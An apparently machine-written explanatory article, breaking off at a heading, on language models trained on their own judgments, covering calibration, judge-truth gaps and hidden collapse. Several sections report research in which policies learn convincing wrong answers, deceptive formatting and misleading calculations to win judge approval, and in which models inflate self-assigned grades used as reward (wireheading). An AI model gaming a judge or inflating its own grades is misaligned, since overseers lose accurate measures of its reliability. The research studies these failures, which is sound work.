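# Calibration loss and hidden collapse when language models are trained on their own judgments

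## What is a self-judging training loop, and what does it mean for a model to be calibrated?

A self-judging training loop trains a language model over several rounds, using the model's own judgments, votes or confidence to set the reward or choose the training data. In its role as the writer of answers, the model is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that adjusts a system's behaviour to increase a numerical reward. Each round changes the policy, which then writes the answers for the next round.

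Most training takes its reward from outside the model. A program can compare a mathematical answer with a known solution or run code against tests. For open-ended requests, developers have relied on people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy is trained to score well with that reward model. Human labels are expensive, and they become more so as reasoning traces lengthen and tasks approach expert difficulty, as Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey of reward sources. A self-judging loop avoids this expense but gives up an independent check. Yang, Fu and colleagues warn that miscalibration, correlated errors and exploitation of the reward become more likely as feedback depends less on independent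 evidence.

### The self-rewarding loop of 2024

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, described the version of the loop that much later work adopted. They first gave the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 supervised training on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. An earlier fine-tuned version of the model wrote the sample gradings, and the researchers kept those that ranked answers as human annotators had. The resulting model counts as iteration 1, so only iterations 2 and 3 learned from rewards the model gave its own answers.

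Each round of self-rewarding then began with a fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writing new prompts in the style of the human ones. The policy wrote four answers to each prompt. The policy then read each answer together with a grading prompt, wrote a short justification and gave a score out of 5. Scores varied between attempts, so it graded each answer three times and the loop used the average. The loop paired the highest-scoring answer, as preferred, with the lowest-scoring one, as rejected, and discarded pairs with equal scores. Training on 3,964 such pairs produced iteration 2. That model wrote and graded the next batch of answers, and training on 6,942 pairs from that batch produced iteration 3.

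The grading prompt awarded one point each for relevance, coverage of the question, usefulness, clear organisation in the manner of an AI assistant, and an expert, well-tailored answer. It had no criterion for correctness. A model that notices an error may still mark the answer down, but a fluent, wrong answer could earn most of the points under these instructions.

The training step was direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for RLHF. The derivation starts from RLHF's own objective: earn a high reward without moving far from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. The policy that best meets this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model multiplied by exp(reward/β), where β sets how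 strongly training holds the policy near the reference. Turned around, the relation expresses the reward through the two models' probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Two answers to the same prompt share that term, so it cancels when one compares them. What remains, for a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, is

loss = −log σ( β·log(p(w)/p₀(w)) − β·log(p(l)/p₀(l)) )

where p is the probability under the model in training, p₀ the probability under the reference model, and σ the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. At the start p equals p₀ and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. With β at 0.1, the value in the self-rewarding experiments, doubling the probability of w and halving that of l brings the loss down to about 0.626. Each update raises the likelihood of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and weighs most heavily the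 pairs that the model still orders wrongly. No separate reward model is necessary.

This formula has no term for whether an answer is correct. Rafailov and colleagues designed it for pairs labelled by people, but the self-rewarding loop used the model's own labels. When the model preferred a wrong answer to a right one, DPO trained it towards the wrong one.

The headline result was a win rate on the 805 prompts of the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, for which another model, GPT-4, compared each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. The table shows that win rate alongside other measures that Yuan and colleagues published for the same three models.

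| Measure | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Agreement of the model's gradings with human rankings, pair by pair | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length, in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Natural Questions score (short factual questions) | 35.48 | 33.07 | 31.86 |
| GSM8K score (grade-school mathematics) | 60.27 | 59.29 | 57.70 |

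Measures of preference rose while scores on the two tests with definite answers fell slightly. Three members of the research team, who did not know which model had written each answer, also preferred the later models on a sample of 50 instructions, so the gain did not depend only on GPT-4's judgments. Length may explain some of the gain, since judges tend to rate longer answers higher, a problem the researchers raised. They regarded the factual and mathematical scores as roughly stable, and suggested that the training prompts had little to do with those skills. The decline was a few points in a single training run, and iteration 3 still outscored the original Llama 2 on both tests. It is therefore weak evidence of damage, but the win rate alone would not have revealed it.

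In the conference version, Yuan and colleagues added a fourth round, which reached 22.97%. The gain per round had fallen from 5.44 points to 5.06 to 2.53, and they expected the gains to stop eventually. Because the original method did poorly on mathematics, a successor, *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), had the model judge individual reasoning steps instead of whole answers. Another successor, Meta-Rewarding, also has the model judge its own judgments. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) says this was meant to address the problem that a judge which stops improving limits the quality of the feedback and leads to reward hacking, in which a policy gains reward without doing the task better.

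### Where a self-made reward comes from

The score out of 5 is a verdict that the model writes as text. *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler verdict for arithmetic puzzles and integrals. Its judge receives the question and the proposed solution and outputs "correct" or "incorrect". Both designs use a reference-free judge, meaning a model that scores an answer without seeing a correct one. The argument for such judges is that checking an answer is easier than finding one. In the puzzle game Countdown, for example, a player might have to make 19 from the numbers 2, 3, 5 and 7. Finding (7 × 3) − 2 takes some search, but checking that it equals 19 takes only two arithmetic steps.

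Simonds and colleagues froze their judge at its starting weights, whereas the judge in the 2024 loop changed along with the policy. With a frozen judge, a higher pass rate must come from a change in the answers, for better or worse, but if the judge is also changing, the increase may come from more lenient grading.

A training loop can use a majority vote instead of asking the model for a verdict. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) samples 64 answers to a question that has no label and treats the most frequent final answer as correct. An answer that a loop treats as correct because the model produced or preferred it is called a pseudo-label. Samples that match the pseudo-label earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, and reinforcement learning makes the rewarded answers more likely. Suppose 30 of the 64 samples give 12 as the final answer, 20 give 15, and the rest are scattered among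 other answers. The loop rewards 12, though fewer than half the samples agreed on it. If the correct answer is 15, the 20 correct samples earn nothing.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, split the error of such votes into two parts. The first is sampling error, which arises because the most frequent answer in a small sample may not be the model's most probable answer. Drawing more samples reduces this error. The second is bias, which arises when the model's most probable answer is wrong. More samples then make the vote settle on the wrong answer more reliably, and this bias cannot in general be identified without an outside source of truth. Voting also requires answers that a program can match with one another, so it suits mathematics far better than essays.

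A third kind of reward is confidence itself. A language model writes in tokens, fragments of words that it produces one at a time, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, collected several rewards built from these probabilities. One is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens:

r = (1/n) · Σ log p(token t | the prompt and the tokens before t)

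Another reward is negative entropy. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so this reward is highest when nearly all the probability is on one token. Suppose an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, which gives the whole sequence a probability of 0.36. If training raises each token's probability to 0.99, the sequence's probability rises to 0.97 and the reward rises too, whether or not the answer is true.

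The names of these methods can be misleading. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a loop whose reward is the log-probability of an answer under the current policy, and calls this a self-reward by "LLM-as-a-Judge", although the model writes no verdict. He and colleagues study votes and confidence on problems with checkable answers, and leave open-ended self-rewarding of the 2024 kind outside their scope. Extending a finding from one source of reward to another therefore requires separate evidence.

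Without a judge, a vote or a confidence score, a self-judging loop is just retraining on the model's own answers. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) studied this limiting case in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, using Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. In each of five rounds, the model answers 3,000 factual questions once each, then trains on every answer as a pseudo-label, right or wrong. Because nothing selects among the answers, this kind of experiment separates the effects of repeated training from the effects of mistakes in judging.

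Several laboratories published training runs with self-made rewards in 2025 and 2026, using models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. At Tufa Labs, Simonds and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model write practice integrals, solve them and grade its own solutions. Researchers at Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Laboratory applied TTRL to models of up to 32 billion parameters. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model writes a grading scheme for each subtask and uses it to score its own work. The trained agent succeeded on 74.84% of tasks on average, against 73.10% when a much stronger outside model wrote and applied the scheme. Without training the scheme-writing against verified outcomes, the figure fell to 72.26%. It is hard to tell from public documents how any such training affects the confidence of flagship models. For *Calibration as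 a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) checked the technical reports and model cards of nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, and found no calibration figures. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did include some.

### Calibration and confidence ranking

A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, since a single answer is either right or wrong. It differs from accuracy because a weak model can be well calibrated if its confidence is suitably low.

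Measuring calibration requires a confidence figure and a judgment of correctness for each answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish three forms of confidence. A program can compute it from token probabilities, the model can state it in words ("I am 80% sure"), or a reader can infer it from hedging and refusals. A model's token probabilities may be well calibrated while its stated confidence is not, or the reverse, so a result about one form does not necessarily apply to the others.

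The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the distance between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the distances, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy of group − mean confidence of group|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and gets 70 right, then gives another 100 with 60% confidence and gets 60 right. Its confidence is 0.20 higher than its accuracy in the first group and equal to its accuracy in the second. Each group holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. The result depends partly on where researchers set the boundaries between groups, and they seldom justify that choice in published work.

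A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence scores don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model assigns 70% confidence to each of 100 answers, and 70 of them are right. Its ECE is zero because its confidence matches its accuracy, but the scores don't help a user find the 30 wrong answers because all 100 have the same score.

This model lacks confidence ranking, the tendency of correct answers to receive higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means no better than chance. The model with uniform 70% confidence scores 0.5, and the model with two groups does only slightly better, at about 0.555.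 Its 130 right and 70 wrong answers form 9,100 pairs, and the right answer has higher confidence in 2,800 of them, lower confidence in 1,800, and equal confidence in 4,500. Relabeling its 90% answers as 70% lowers the ECE from 0.10 to zero but leaves the AUROC at 0.555, because the order of the answers does not change.

A model can also be poorly calibrated even when its confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. If it gave 99% confidence to 50 right answers and 98% to 50 wrong ones, its AUROC would be 1, but its average confidence would be 98.5%, nearly twice its accuracy of 50%.

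Much of the miscalibration in language models is in the *confidence level*, meaning how sure the model is overall, and a single number can often correct it. A model computes a raw score for each possible answer, then converts the scores into probabilities. Dividing all the scores by a factor above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, and a factor below 1 makes them more extreme. Researchers call this factor a temperature. It has the same form as the setting that controls randomness when a model generates text, but here it only adjusts the measured confidence. At the start of the experiment by Sumit and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B answered 57.3% of 600 multiple-choice questions correctly with a mean confidence of 96.3%, and its ECE was 0.391. After they fitted one factor on half of the questions, the ECE on the other half was 0.074. Rescaling cannot in general repair the ranking of answers by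 confidence, which had an AUROC of 0.711 for this model.

Raw ECE is a poor guide to how training changes confidence, because a model can be badly calibrated before training starts. Sumit and colleagues therefore calibrate the starting model once, keep the same calibration factor in later rounds, and record the calibration drift, which is mean confidence minus accuracy. A positive value means the model has become more confident than its accuracy warrants.

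All these measures require answers that can be marked right or wrong, as in mathematics, multiple-choice tests, short factual questions and code with tests. There is no settled way to define correctness or confidence for essays, advice and most of the open-ended requests that the 2024 loop trained on.

### Hidden collapse and model collapse

Hidden collapse occurs when a model's true reliability falls or stays low while the training loop's own measures hold steady or rise. Depending on the loop, these measures are the judge's scores, the share of samples that agree with the majority, or average confidence. They all come from the model being trained, so a fault in the model can affect both its answers and the measure used to check them.

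Detecting the condition requires information from outside the loop. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) audits a loop with an anchor set, a group of questions whose answers are independently known and are kept out of the judge's prompts and the training. The judge pass rate is the share of answers that the judge accepts, and the judge–truth gap is the pass rate minus the share of answers that are correct on the anchor set. In one of Zhou's experiments, the pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while accuracy stayed near 0.20, leaving a gap of about 0.74.

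Accuracy did not fall there, and the definition does not require it to. If a loop's scores rise without any real improvement, they mislead anyone who relies on them. A model can also become less reliable when only its confidence changes. If it grows more confident in its wrong answers while its accuracy stays the same, an accuracy benchmark will show no change, but people who use its confidence to decide what to check will miss more errors.

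Model collapse is a different failure, and researchers have studied it for longer. When a model trains repeatedly on text that models generated, its output becomes less varied, rare content disappears, and performance on tasks eventually falls. This can happen without a judge or a reward, because any finite sample can easily miss rare material, and whatever one round's sample leaves out is less likely to appear in the next. Researchers usually look for collapse by measuring retained knowledge, benchmark accuracy or distance from the original distribution of text, and Sumit and colleagues note that these measurements leave out confidence. A loop can have both failures or only one. For example, a policy may keep its full variety of answers and still win approval for wrong ones, or a model may lose rare facts while every test detects the loss.

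The literature uses the word "collapse" inconsistently. He et al. use "model collapse" for training runs in which performance rises and then falls as the model optimises a reward it generates itself, and they use the number of training steps before the fall to measure how good the model was initially. Such a run counts as hidden collapse if the reward keeps rising after accuracy starts to fall, whether or not the model has lost rare content.

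## Why can a model's approval of its own answers rise when the answers are no more correct?

A reference-free judge's verdict depends on the question, the answer and the judge model's knowledge. The judge could solve the problem and compare results, or it could go by appearance, such as whether the steps seem to follow, whether the numbers come from the question and whether the result is a plausible size. Correct answers often have these features, which is why a judge can be useful. But wrong answers can have them too, and training that rewards approval makes those wrong answers more common.

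Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, calculated how good a judge could be if it always worked the problem out. In their model, the judge finds its own answer and accepts the one it is shown if the two match. Let c be the probability that the judge's own answer is right and k the number of possible answers, and suppose its mistakes fall evenly on the k − 1 wrong ones. The judge then accepts correct answers at a rate of c and wrong answers at a rate of (1 − c)/(k − 1). The AUROC of its verdicts is

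AUROC = ½ × (1 + c − (1 − c)/(k − 1))

On four-option questions, a judge that is right 25% of the time scores 0.5, which is chance. For free-form answers, where two solvers rarely make the same mistake by accident, the formula approaches (1 + c)/2. Real judges can do worse if they tend to make the same mistakes as the policy, because they will endorse those mistakes. This seems especially likely in a loop where one model is both judge and policy.

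Qwen3-4B, the judge in Zhou's experiment, fell well short of this limit. Working alone, it solved 93% of the problems, a rate for which the formula gives an AUROC of 0.965. When it saw the policy's answers, it accepted 96% of the correct ones and 65% of the wrong ones, an AUROC of 0.66, even though its instructions told it to solve each problem independently. Zhou concludes that a judge looking at an answer scores its plausibility. The comparison supports this because the model could solve most of the problems it misjudged. Making the judge commit to its own answer before judging removed nearly all of these errors.

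### The arithmetic of the gap

Two error rates link the judge pass rate to accuracy. One is the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. The other is the false-negative rate, the share of correct answers that it rejects. Every accepted answer is either correct or wrong, so

pass rate = accuracy × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate

Subtracting accuracy from both sides gives the judge–truth gap:

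gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-negative rate

The first term is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted, and the second is the share that are correct but rejected. The gap is largest when the judge accepts everything, which makes the false-positive rate 1 and the false-negative rate 0. Therefore

gap ≤ 1 − accuracy

If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, its judge can overstate its success by at most 10 percentage points. At 20% accuracy, the judge can overstate it by up to 80.

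Before training, Zhou's model had an accuracy of 0.209, a false-positive rate of 0.651 and a judge separation of 0.313. The judge therefore accepted 0.651 + 0.313 = 0.964 of the correct answers. The pass rate should then be 0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.201 + 0.515 = 0.716, which is the rate Zhou measured. This identity holds for any judge, so the match only confirms that the figures are consistent. Before any training, 72% of the answers the judge accepted (0.515 / 0.716) were already wrong.

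On the same figures, training might favour persuasion over correctness. If the judge's error rates stay fixed, a 10-point gain in accuracy raises the pass rate by only 3.1 points, because the judge accepts correct answers only 31.3 points more often than wrong ones. If accuracy stays fixed but the policy's wrong answers become convincing enough for the judge to accept them 10 points more often, the pass rate rises by 7.9 points. As wrong answers become more convincing, judge separation shrinks, which reduces the advantage of a correct answer over a wrong one.

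Zhou's loop trained the model on pairs that ranked an answer the judge accepted above one it rejected. About 97% of the rejected answers and 72% of the accepted ones were wrong, so random pairing would have put two wrong answers in about 70% of the pairs. Such a pair can't teach the model which answer is right, only push it towards whatever makes one wrong answer more acceptable to the judge than another.

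Selection can widen the gap between a model's approval of its answers and their correctness, even without training. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 recent coding problems and then choose among them by its own judgment. Unit tests hidden from the judge determined which programs worked. With one program per problem, the judge's pass rate was 0.20 above the share that worked. With 16 to choose from, the gap grew to 0.588, while the share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 0.27 to 0.29. A larger pool gave the judge more chances to find a faulty program that it would accept.

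### Self-play on grade-school mathematics

Zhou's main experiment used self-play, in which one model writes the answers and judges them. It tested models from the open Qwen3 family on word problems from GSM8K. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions and scored every answer from 0 to 1. Answers scoring 0.5 or more counted as accepted. The loop paired accepted and rejected answers to the same question and trained the model on the pairs with DPO.

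Zhou switched off the policy's longer reasoning mode and required it to return only a final answer and a trace of its working in a fixed format. Zhou did this to keep accuracy low, because the number of wrong answers limits how large the gap can be.

As mentioned earlier, the pass rate rose from 0.716 to 0.938 while accuracy stayed flat. These figures are averages over three runs of the 4-billion-parameter model with different random seeds, tested on 1,319 questions. The final gap between pass rate and accuracy was close to 0.791, the largest possible at the starting accuracy. In one of these runs, the false-positive rate rose from 0.651 to 0.906 while acceptance of correct answers stayed at about 0.96, so nearly all the additional approvals were of wrong answers.

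To rule out a more lenient judge as the cause, Zhou used the starting model as a fixed judge of wrong answers from before and after training. On 128 test questions, its false-positive rate rose from 0.65 to 0.89 for the 4B model, from 0.44 to 0.93 for the 8B model and from 0.60 to 0.89 for the 14B model. The wrong answers had therefore become more convincing to the same judge. The accepted wrong answers became shorter on average, so padding does not explain the rise. They were tidy solutions with faulty arithmetic, and judges from other model families also accepted more of them.

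The table gives the averages of three runs at each model size on those 128 questions, which were somewhat easier for the 4B model than the full test. The ceiling is 1 minus the accuracy before training.

| Model size | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Pass rate after | Gap after | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 0.180 | 0.159 | 0.794 | 0.635 | 0.820 |
| 4B | 0.305 | 0.299 | 0.909 | 0.609 | 0.695 |
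| 8B | 0.320 | 0.331 | 0.951 | 0.620 | 0.680 |
| 14B | 0.422 | 0.391 | 0.922 | 0.531 | 0.578 |

The 14B model had the smallest gap because it made fewer mistakes, but its gap was the largest as a share of the maximum possible, at 92% compared with 77% for the smallest model. Greater size did not make these models more reliable at judging their own remaining errors.

More rounds changed little. Over five rounds, the pass rate levelled off near 0.9 and accuracy rose by an average of 0.024, which was within the variation between runs.

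A control run shows that the judge's reward, rather than DPO alone, caused the inflation. Zhou kept the algorithm and the data but preferred answers that exactly matched the known solution. The gap then moved by less than 0.01 and accuracy rose by 0.03, whereas training on the judge's verdicts raised the pass rate by 0.14 with no gain in accuracy. Because even a perfect reward raised accuracy so little in such a short run, the experiment is much better evidence that approval can inflate than that self-judgment can never teach a model anything.

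Zhou repeated the loop five times with Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, and the result recurred in only three runs. Each run was tested on 256 questions. In those three runs, the pass rate rose from about 0.65 to between 0.81 and 0.86 and the false-positive rate rose from 0.54 to between 0.75 and 0.82, while accuracy stayed near 0.24. The other two runs showed no significant change in the pass rate. The runs differed only in their random seed, so a single run without inflation is weak evidence that a loop is safe. The three inflated runs also produced longer answers, with 40% to 44% hitting the length limit, up from 14%. Longer answers may therefore have contributed to the inflation in Gemma, though they did not in Qwen3.

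A similar test with Llama-3.1-8B found a weaker effect. At the start, that model accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers, so training had few approved mistakes to reinforce.

### Does the effect survive normal reasoning?

When Zhou let the 4B model reason at length, it answered 84% of a set of modified GSM8K questions correctly before self-play, and the gap afterwards was only 0.086. This figure comes from a single run. The judge was still far from reliable after training, accepting 54% of the wrong answers, but there were fewer wrong answers for it to accept. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the model began at 89% accuracy and the gap was −0.041. A negative gap means the judge rejected more correct answers than it accepted wrong ones, and self-play produced no inflation there.

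The coding experiment is evidence that the problem isn't limited to models with their reasoning switched off. Qwen3-1.7B reasoned at length there and still got only about 30% of the programs right. A task that is hard enough for the model leaves as much room for error as restricting its reasoning does. A benchmark's difficulty is therefore a poor guide by itself to whether the problem will occur, because the same test can be hard for one model and easy for another.

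In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tested small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, that wrote out their working on GSM8K. Each model trained against a separate, frozen judge, so these were not strictly self-judging loops, but the judges also worked without reference answers. Training used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a question and favours those with above-average rewards. The reward came from the judge's probability of answering "yes" when asked whether the final answer was correct.

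In 12 pairings of policy and judge, average accuracy on held-out questions never rose by more than 0.04. Wang logged how often the judge accepted the policy's answers in 11 of the pairings, and this acceptance rate rose in all of them. With a 3B judge, acceptance of the smaller policy's answers rose from 0.57 to 0.91 while accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.25. With a 1B judge, acceptance reached 1.00 and accuracy fell to 0.02. The strongest judge, a 7B Qwen model, did better, with acceptance rising from 0.47 to 0.58 and accuracy ending where it began, but late in training it was accepting about half of the wrong answers.

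The 7B judge accepted a wrong answer to a problem about three people who drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy worked out each number correctly but added them to get 31 instead of 41. Wang examined 220 wrongly accepted answers. The first error was an arithmetic slip like this one in 54 of them and a faulty plan, such as a missing step or the wrong operation, in 127. A judge can find a slip by redoing one sum, but usually has to understand the whole problem to find a faulty plan.

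Wang also ran a control with a reward for correct answers. It raised the 1.5B policy's accuracy by 0.054, so training that model on the judge's reward missed an available gain. The 0.5B policy showed no detectable gain even with this reward, so its flat accuracy cannot be attributed to the judge.

These experiments also showed that true accuracy logged during training can be misleading. Accuracy on the sampled answers rose in 11 of the 12 pairings, in one case from 0.23 to 0.47. In the four of those 11 that Wang checked, most of the increase came from the policy sampling less randomly, so more samples matched the answer that was already most likely. The accuracy of those most likely answers hardly changed.

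### Accuracy can rise before it falls

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment at Google DeepMind that went differently. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with its hidden reasoning left on. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed, voted eight times on each solution, and the reward was the share of favourable votes. This judge could solve about 67% of the validation problems itself, and the model being trained started slightly below that level.

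Accuracy rose to a peak of about 72.6%, then fell while the reward kept rising and the judge's verdicts agreed less and less with the known answers. Training with a reward based on correct answers reached 77.3%, so the judge's reward produced only part of the possible improvement even at its peak. Kenton and colleagues note that without known answers, a developer cannot tell where the peak is. They also found that accuracy began to fall sooner with a weaker judge. The judge in this experiment was a separate model, weaker than the model being trained, so the results do not establish when accuracy would peak if one model both answered and judged.

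The three experiments show that inflated approval does not depend on a single algorithm or on suppressed reasoning. All three used math problems with one correct final answer, except for Zhou's smaller tests on code and factual questions.

The kind of answer may affect what a policy carries over to new questions. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained 7B and 8B models to answer factual questions in a few words or reply "I don't know". A separate judge gave a reward of 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for "I don't know". On training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the policy trained on its rewards 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was 3 points. The policies had mostly memorised particular wrong answers that earned a reward.

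In one test, the researchers replaced the judge with an arbitrary rule that accepted a fixed 35% of wrong answers, with no pattern to learn. After training, the rule accepted 83% to 85% of the policy's wrong answers on familiar questions but only 35% to 36% on new ones, about the rate expected by chance. Changes in the form of answers did carry over to new questions. When the reward favoured long answers, the policy gave longer ones in all eight runs.

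This seems at odds with Zhou, who found more convincing errors on questions the model had never trained on. The results probably differ because presentation makes up much more of a worked solution than of a short factual answer. A policy can learn a layout or a confident way of setting out steps and use it on any word problem, whereas a wrong date is persuasive for only one question. Yue and Vance also used a penalty that kept the policy close to the starting model, which Wang did not. When they removed the penalty, accuracy fell by half in two runs with a lenient judge.

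A lenient judge still did harm, even though transfer was limited. On new questions, a Llama model trained with such a judge gave 18 wrong answers per 100, compared with 11 for a model trained with the correct answers. The judge had accepted so many guesses that the model never learned when to say "I don't know".

### When the model writes its own reward

In the experiments so far, the policy could raise its reward only by writing an answer that a judge would accept. If the model can set the reward directly, it can raise it without improving or even disguising its answers. Researchers call it *wireheading* when an agent gains reward by manipulating the measurement of its performance. The name comes from experiments in which rats stimulated their brains' pleasure centres through implanted electrodes.

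In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) studied a model that writes an answer, gives itself a grade from 0 to 1 and receives that grade as its reward. They proved that awarding itself the top grade is the model's best strategy, assuming that this manipulation is available in every situation and always earns the maximum reward of 1, while honest work earns at most some amount r below 1 on average.

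The proof compares two ways to begin. Let γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, be the discount that makes later rewards count for less. Manipulating at every step earns

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

No strategy can earn more, since 1 is the highest possible reward at each step. If the model works honestly at the first step and does as well as possible afterwards, it earns at most

r + γ/(1 − γ)

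The first total exceeds the second by at least 1 − r, which is positive, and the comparison does not include the quality of the answer. For example, if r is 0.8 and γ is 0.9, constant manipulation gives a total of 10, and one honest step lowers it to at most 9.8.

In practice, Africa and Ting expect wireheading when the model can influence how its reward is measured, that influence persists from round to round, and manipulation keeps earning more reward than honest work. The lemma identifies the best strategy for the given reward but does not prove that a particular training run will find it.

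To test whether training would produce this, they gave Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic and one-sentence summaries of news articles. Each run lasted 500 rounds. In the control condition, the reward came from an outside measure and the model gave no grade. In the second condition, the model graded itself but the grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the grade was the reward. The second and third conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them must come from using the grade as the reward.

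Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the average self-grade minus the average score on the outside measure. On summaries, inflation was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and about 0.55 when the reward did not depend on the grade. Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its summary score was near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. On film reviews, inflation reached only about 0.20 even when the grade was the reward. When the reward did not depend on the grade, inflation on arithmetic and film reviews was near zero or negative.

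Part of the 0.55 may reflect a harsh measure more than an overconfident model. The outside measure for summaries was ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference version, so a sound summary in different words can score low. The difference of 0.37 between the conditions is better evidence because both used the same measure. Manipulating the grades also did not always replace doing the task. Mistral inflated its grades on arithmetic but still got 75% of the answers right.

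The lemma does not apply directly to the self-rewarding loop of 2024. There the DPO step trained only on the answers and did not directly reinforce writing high scores. If the model had given every answer 5 out of 5, the loop would have discarded all the pairs as ties. Africa and Ting trained on the grade as well as the answer, so a high grade directly reinforced the habit of giving high grades. Their result covers two models of modest size and a very simple form of manipulation, but it is a reason to avoid using a reward that rises with the model's own grade in a loop that also trains the grading.

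### What would explain a loop that worked

Simonds and colleagues, by contrast, reported in 2025 that training on a model's verdicts worked about as well as training with formal verification of the answers, both on Countdown puzzles and on integrals. The model that graded its own integrals scored well enough to qualify for the MIT Integration Bee, a student calculus competition. Inflated approval does not explain these gains, because the researchers could check the answers independently.

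Part of the explanation may be how easily answers to each task can be checked. Countdown solutions are easy to check, as the earlier example showed, and a judge can check an integral by differentiating the result, which follows fixed rules even when finding the integral took ingenuity. But to be sure of the final answer to a word problem, a judge must largely solve the problem again. Chen and colleagues exclude tasks that are easy to check from their model because a judge can do better on them than its own ability to solve them would suggest. In the gap identity, an easy check keeps the false-positive rate low, which keeps the gap small even when most answers are wrong.

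An easy check helps only if the judge performs it, and the 7B judge that approved 5 + 8 + 28 = 31 did not. Simonds and colleagues also found that when small models served as judges, policies quickly learned to use deceptive formatting and misleading calculations to win approval for wrong answers. GPT-4o, a much stronger model, resisted these tricks. These results agree with the finding that weaker judges are easier to exploit. The main difference is that they also show self-judging can work when the judge is good enough for the task.

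The length of training could also matter. The DeepMind run would have looked like a success if it had stopped at its peak. Researchers could test these explanations directly by training the same policy and judge on Countdown and on word problems, starting from the same accuracy and continuing well after accuracy stops rising. If the results differ because Countdown answers are easier to check, the false-positive rate should stay low on Countdown and climb on the word problems. If both rates climb, the favourable result was probably due more to a strong judge or an early stop.

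## Why does training on its own answers make a model overconfident?

Training on its own answers can make a model overconfident even without a judge, but it does not always do so. Sumit and colleagues point out that if the model trains on exact samples from its own distribution, the average effect on its parameters is zero.

To see why, let p(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y. Ordinary fine-tuning raises log p(y) for each training answer, so each answer pushes the parameters in the direction ∇log p(y), the gradient. When the model samples its training answers from p, the average push is

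Σ p(y) ∇log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0

The first step holds because ∇log p(y) equals ∇p(y)/p(y), so p(y) cancels. The second swaps the sum and the gradient. The probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero.

Suppose a model gives answer A with probability 0.7 and answer B with probability 0.3. Training on A raises A's raw score in proportion to 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and training on B lowers A's score in proportion to 0.7. The model samples A 70% of the time, so the average change in A's score is proportional to 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.

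This result holds only on average. A finite sample always contains slightly too many of some answers, and the training algorithm adds its own noise, so the model will still change. But there should be no steady push towards higher confidence.

### Two common choices that raise confidence

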